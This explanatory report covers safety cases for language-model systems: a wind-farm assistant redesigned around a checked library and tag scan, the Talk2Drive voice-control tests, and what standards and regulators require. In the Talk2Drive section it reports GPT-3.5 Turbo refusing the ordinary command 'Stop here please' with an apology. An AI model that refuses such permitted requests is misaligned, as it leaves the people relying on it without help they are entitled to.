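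Reviewers of hallucination metrics will often need to challenge the inference from a measurement to the goal it supports. Suppose a supplier supports the goal "The detector stops most dangerous answers" with a measured AUC of 0.85. The measurement may be sound, but the inference is weak because an AUC does not determine how many dangerous answers the detector stops at the threshold in use.

A small black square on an arrow links to a separate argument about confidence in that step. For a test result, that argument should cover how the engineers sampled the questions and corrected for the grader's errors.

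### Why the assistant's first case fails

The top goal needs a definition of "acceptably safe". Suppose the wind farm's operator will accept at most one injury in 50 years from the assistant's errors. If one dangerous action in 50 injures someone, as in the earlier estimates, the limit is one dangerous action a year caused by wrong answers.

The present assistant falls far short of this. Its detector misses about 40 dangerous answers a year, and technicians would act on 12 to 36 of them. An assessor can attach these figures to the top goal as counter-evidence and cross the goal out.

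More testing would only confirm the problem. A better model might solve it, but if the detector and the technicians performed as before, the model would have to cut its dangerous answers from 200 a year to about 6 to 17. Even that might not be enough, because its remaining errors may be the consistent ones that detectors tend to miss. The engineers decide to change what the assistant is allowed to display.

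### A case for a restricted assistant

In the new design, the engineers copy every torque, limit and isolation procedure from the manuals into a checked library. When a technician asks about one of these, the model only picks an entry, and ordinary software displays the entry unaltered. The tablet hides the entry until the technician scans a matching tag on the part. For all other questions, the tablet shows links to documents. Technicians no longer read anything the model has written.

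The context of the case is this wind farm, its current turbines and a stated version of the software. The case assumes that at most one dangerous action in 50 injures someone.

| Goal | Claim | Evidence | A doubt to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | The assistant is acceptably safe for trained technicians | G2 to G8 together | Did the technicians have a say in the limit of one injury in 50 years? |
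| G2 | The engineers know the ways in which a wrong entry could hurt someone | Failure mode analysis, accident records | Did anyone ask the contractors who work there in summer? |
| G3 | The tablet displays only library entries and links | Code review, software tests | Could an error message contain text from the model? |
| G4 | Every entry matches the manual in force | Two people's checks of each entry, document-control records | What if the manual is wrong? |
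| G5 | The model picks a wrong entry for fewer than 1 in 150 safety questions | 448 test questions with no wrong entry | Do the questions include mistyped bolt numbers? |
| G6 | The scan stops at least 95% of wrong entries | 59 planted wrong entries, all stopped | Do neighbouring bolts share a tag? |
| G7 | Technicians can work safely when the assistant declines or fails | Drills with the printed manual | What if a colleague is trapped? |
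| G8 | The evidence applies to the version in use | Version records, daily checks | Can the supplier change the model without notice? |

The limits in G5 and G6 come from the limit on dangerous actions. Technicians ask 3,000 questions a year about torques, limits and isolation, so

3,000 × 1/150 × 5% = 1 dangerous action a year

This calculation assumes that technicians act on every wrong entry that gets past the scan, so the case does not depend on their vigilance. Each test supports its limit with 95% confidence, but the chance that at least one of the two limits is wrong can be as high as 10%, and the confidence argument has to include this.

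Only G5 rests on a hallucination metric. The other goals depend on restricted outputs (G3), an independent check (G6), a safe fallback (G7), and ordinary engineering work such as document control. If G3 or G4 fails, a perfect score on G5 gives little assurance, because the technician can read a wrong torque even when the model picks the right entry.

The doubt about G6 is the most serious in the table. A model is more likely to confuse two neighbouring bolts than two parts at opposite ends of the turbine. If neighbours share a tag, the scan will miss the mistakes that the model tends to make. The 59 planted errors should therefore be wrong entries that the model has picked, or close imitations of them. The assessor should also ask whether the tags and the library come from the same parts register, since one mistake there could make both wrong.

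The assumption about injuries also needs checking. If one dangerous action in five injures someone, the farm can expect an injury every five years, even if all its other evidence is sound.

The restricted assistant is much less useful than the original because it is essentially a search tool and cannot explain a procedure or combine two pages into one answer. If the farm wants to restore free-text answers, even if only for questions about forms and diagrams, it needs a new goal and new evidence, because the earlier test cannot rule out about 100 dangerous answers a year to such questions.

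### The incomplete argument for Talk2Drive

Feakins and colleagues attempted a safety argument for a much harder case, the voice-control system Talk2Drive. They tested it with four language models and 30 spoken commands, ten each for motorway, junction and parking scenarios. For every command, they compared the model's action with the one given by a simple set of keyword rules.

| Model | Agreement with the keyword rules | Mean delay | Longest delay |
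|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19 of 30 (63%) | 17.5 s (language model alone) | 105 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 of 30 (57%) | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |

Feakins and colleagues stress that the agreement rate measures how often a model matches the keyword rules, not how often it is right. For "Please speed up", the rules chose a lane change to the left, and all four models counted as agreeing because they did the same. For "The front vehicle is weird", the rules moved the car to the right, while GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed. That counted as a disagreement, although slowing down behind a strange vehicle may well be the better choice.

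The ranking of the models also means little. Only four commands separate the best from the worst, and because the researchers spoke each command live, the speech recogniser made different mistakes for different models. When the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, the recogniser gave Claude an empty transcript, and Claude ordered a change to the left lane. In another run, the recogniser reduced "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" to "you". Gemini then ordered a stop, which matched the keyword rules, but it could hardly have inferred the request from that transcript.

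The failures are more informative than the percentages. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Stop here please" by apologising that it could not assist. A car at 30 metres per second travels 55 metres during the shortest mean delay in the table, and more than three kilometres in 105 seconds. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models which reason at length before answering are unsuitable for cars. They measured only one such model and abandoned a second because it was too slow, so faster reasoning models could change that conclusion. They present the study as proof that these failures can happen and do not estimate how often.

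Their GSN argument starts from a claim about the voice-controlled feature in a particular vehicle and narrows to one hazardous event, delayed steering. It covers two causes, latency and value misalignment. Value misalignment is the automotive standard ISO/PAS 8800's term for system behaviour that departs from human values or from what people intend the system to do. To address misalignment, the builder has to select a suitable model, evaluate it and add guardrails.

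Feakins and colleagues could not complete either branch, because the delays undermine the latency goals, the errors in the test undermine the evaluation goal, and it was unclear to them how a safety monitor would work. They were right to leave these gaps visible. A complete case would also need a branch for hallucination, which they list among the remaining risks. The evidence for that branch would have to come from people who label the right action for each command in its traffic situation. Even if the system chose the correct action in 30 out of 30 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate would still be about one in ten.

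### The developer, the builder and the silent update

A carmaker that trains its own pedestrian detector can document the whole process, from collecting the images to testing the finished network. Feakins and colleagues explain that a company building a system with a bought language model does not have this record. The model's developer has it but does not know which car or turbine the model will be used in.

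The developer's safety evidence does not close this gap. Habli and colleagues note that safety work on general-purpose models has concentrated on dangerous capabilities and misuse, such as help with biological weapons. A report that a model resists such requests is irrelevant to G5, which concerns whether the model can tell one bolt from another.

The builder can also lose evidence it already has. Suppose the supplier replaces the model but keeps the old name. The 448 clean answers then come from a model that no longer runs at the wind farm. The new model may be better, but G5 has no support until the engineers repeat the test on it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes the general point that extrapolating from past performance requires the future to resemble the past, and it lists software updates among the changes an assurance case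 has to address.

A contract can require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version running for a fixed period. The supplier cannot silently update a model that the company has downloaded and stored on its own machines, although the model's training remains just as obscure.

If the wind farm rents its model, the engineers can at least check for changes. Suppose the software runs the same 100 questions through the model every morning and compares the chosen entries with the right ones. If an update raises the share of wrong entries to 2%, the first morning's check has an 87% chance of finding at least one. At 1%, which is still above the limit of 1 in 150, the chance is only 63%. Repeating the check on later mornings does little to raise these chances if the new model gets the same questions right each time.

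The daily check can raise an alarm but cannot replace the lost evidence. After an alarm, the tablet should fall back to a plain menu of library entries until the new model passes a fresh test of 448 questions.

### How much trust the model can earn

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on learned components. From the "dependability" perspective, engineers trust the component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they understand thoroughly. From the "trustworthiness" perspective, careful training, testing and internal safeguards can justify trust in the component itself. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the first but grant that both have merit and that practical designs lie somewhere between them.

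Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a test without failures is the only evidence about a system, the system has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Engineers who have examined a conventional program and are 95% confident that it contains no faults can expect it to run without failure for about ten times as long as the test. Nobody can examine a language model in this way, so its builder cannot claim the longer failure-free period.

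Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that fixing observed errors makes a language model safe, and borrow an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion demands. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, the first system's developers will have seen nearly all of its faults, but the second system's developers will have seen only about 1% of theirs. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to resemble the second system. This is a judgement about how the models' errors are distributed, and it may be too pessimistic for a narrow task such as choosing among a few hundred entries.

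Bloomfield and Rushby's objection to internal guardrails is harder to answer. If engineers instruct a model never to guess a torque, the same model that guesses torques has to follow the instruction. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want guards outside the model and ask developers to provide the connections that builders need to attach them.

External guards also have limits. Automatic emergency braking needs little more than a radar and the laws of motion, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) acknowledge in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that it can brake needlessly and cause a rear-end collision. A guard that has to recognise pedestrians needs machine learning too, which raises the original assurance problem again. Nobody has a simple guard that can check a free-text repair explanation.

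In the same paper, Bloomfield and Rushby go too far when they argue that language models lack any model of the world and are therefore "completely unpredictable". The wind farm's engineers can predict, within limits, how often a fixed version of the model will err on a stable mix of questions, though not which answers will be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow that implicit world models may emerge in training.

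Habli and colleagues give evidence about the model a definite place in a larger case. Their BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") has four linked modules:

- an ethics argument, which covers who benefits, who bears the risk and whether people keep enough control
- a system argument, which covers hazards, monitoring, backups and human oversight, both inside and outside the intended conditions of use
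- an argument for a model with a specific purpose, which covers its data, training, testing and deployment
- an argument for a general-purpose model, which covers its capabilities and guardrails

The ethics argument sits at the top, the system argument supports it, and one or both of the model arguments support the system argument. At the wind farm, the ethics module would have to address how the operator saves time while the technicians bear the risk. G5 belongs in the module for a specific purpose, where Habli and colleagues would also put the case for using retrieval.

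In one of their examples, a system that learned to recommend drug doses for sepsis made large, sudden dose changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Such changes can raise or lower a patient's blood pressure dangerously. Retraining the model with a penalty for these changes cut the figure to 8%. The researchers had traced a clinical hazard to a behaviour they could measure and reduce, which supports the view that work on the component itself is worthwhile. But 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so a system that used this model would also need a limit on dose changes imposed from outside the model.

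For the wind farm, the dispute is about how much of the risk reduction should come from the model and how much from the scan. Each row below shows a split that gives the same limit of one dangerous action a year.

| Wrong entries by the model | Wrong entries the scan must stop | Clean trials of the model | Clean trials of the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (no trust) | 99.97% | None | 8,986 |
| At most 1 in 150 | 95% | 448 | 59 |
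| At most 1 in 3,000 | None | 8,986 | None |

Sharing the burden between the scan and the model takes far fewer trials than relying entirely on either one. But relying on the scan is easier to justify than relying on the model. The scan compares two numbers, and engineers can read its few lines of code and check every tag, so they may not need thousands of trials. They can't check the model this way. This is a good reason to give the scan more of the burden than the middle row does, and to treat the model's test results as additional protection.

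### What standards and regulators ask for

People who write functional safety standards have mostly sided with Bloomfield and Rushby. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) reported that nobody he knew who was working on the next edition of IEC 61508 saw how a deep neural network could meet the standard's software requirements. Many of these people were instead writing ISO/IEC 22440, a new document on how to use such networks in critical systems by surrounding them with safeguards.

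For cars, Feakins and colleagues use ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, in their argument about latency. They take five methods for addressing value alignment, including adversarial testing and robustness testing, from ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, but they find its treatment of value alignment brief. They cite no acceptable rate of false outputs from either standard, so a carmaker that follows their argument would have to derive its own limit from the hazards.

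The EU's AI Act also sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life. Their makers must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not name a metric or mention hallucination. The European Commission's *Recital 74* adds only that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

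A supplier of the original wind farm assistant could therefore choose which of the assistant's three error rates to declare, from 2% to 12%. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, and it mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. This requirement matches goals such as G7 better than any accuracy figure does.

These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amending regulation postponed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will take effect on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. One reason for the delay was to give companies access to the necessary technical standards first. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement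 methods, so more specific guidance may follow.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI but apparently none that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to its web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations about evidence. It therefore sets no threshold for false outputs.

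The FDA's discussion paper outlines a possible way to assess the risk of a software function. According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the risk would depend on what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and on what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. The discussion paper leaves open how much scrutiny each combination would receive.

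Testing would have two stages, benchmarking and then confirmation in clinical conditions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that manufacturers would fix the scope of the tests, the scoring rules, the expert judges and the acceptance criteria in advance. The manufacturer would propose the threshold and have to defend it. One option for the second stage is shadow deployment, where the software runs alongside normal care. The wind farm could do the same by recording which entries the model picks while technicians keep using the printed manual.

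The FDA paper also addresses the gap between the model's developer and the device maker. Covington reports that the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device, however the developer had tested the model. The agency asks how contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect and respond to model updates. It also suggests that developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, and that device makers could cite this information with the developer's permission. Such a file could help answer questions about training, but it would not replace testing the device on its own task.

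Finally, the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. This might work at the wind farm, because the scan catches most wrong entries before anyone acts on them. At the limit in G5, the model would pick about 20 wrong entries a year and the scan would stop 19. If the monthly count of mismatches rose from one or two to five, the engineers would have reason to withdraw the model, probably before anyone was hurt. If a device's errors are discovered only when a patient gets worse, monitoring provides no such warning, so the manufacturer needs stronger evidence before the first patient uses the device.
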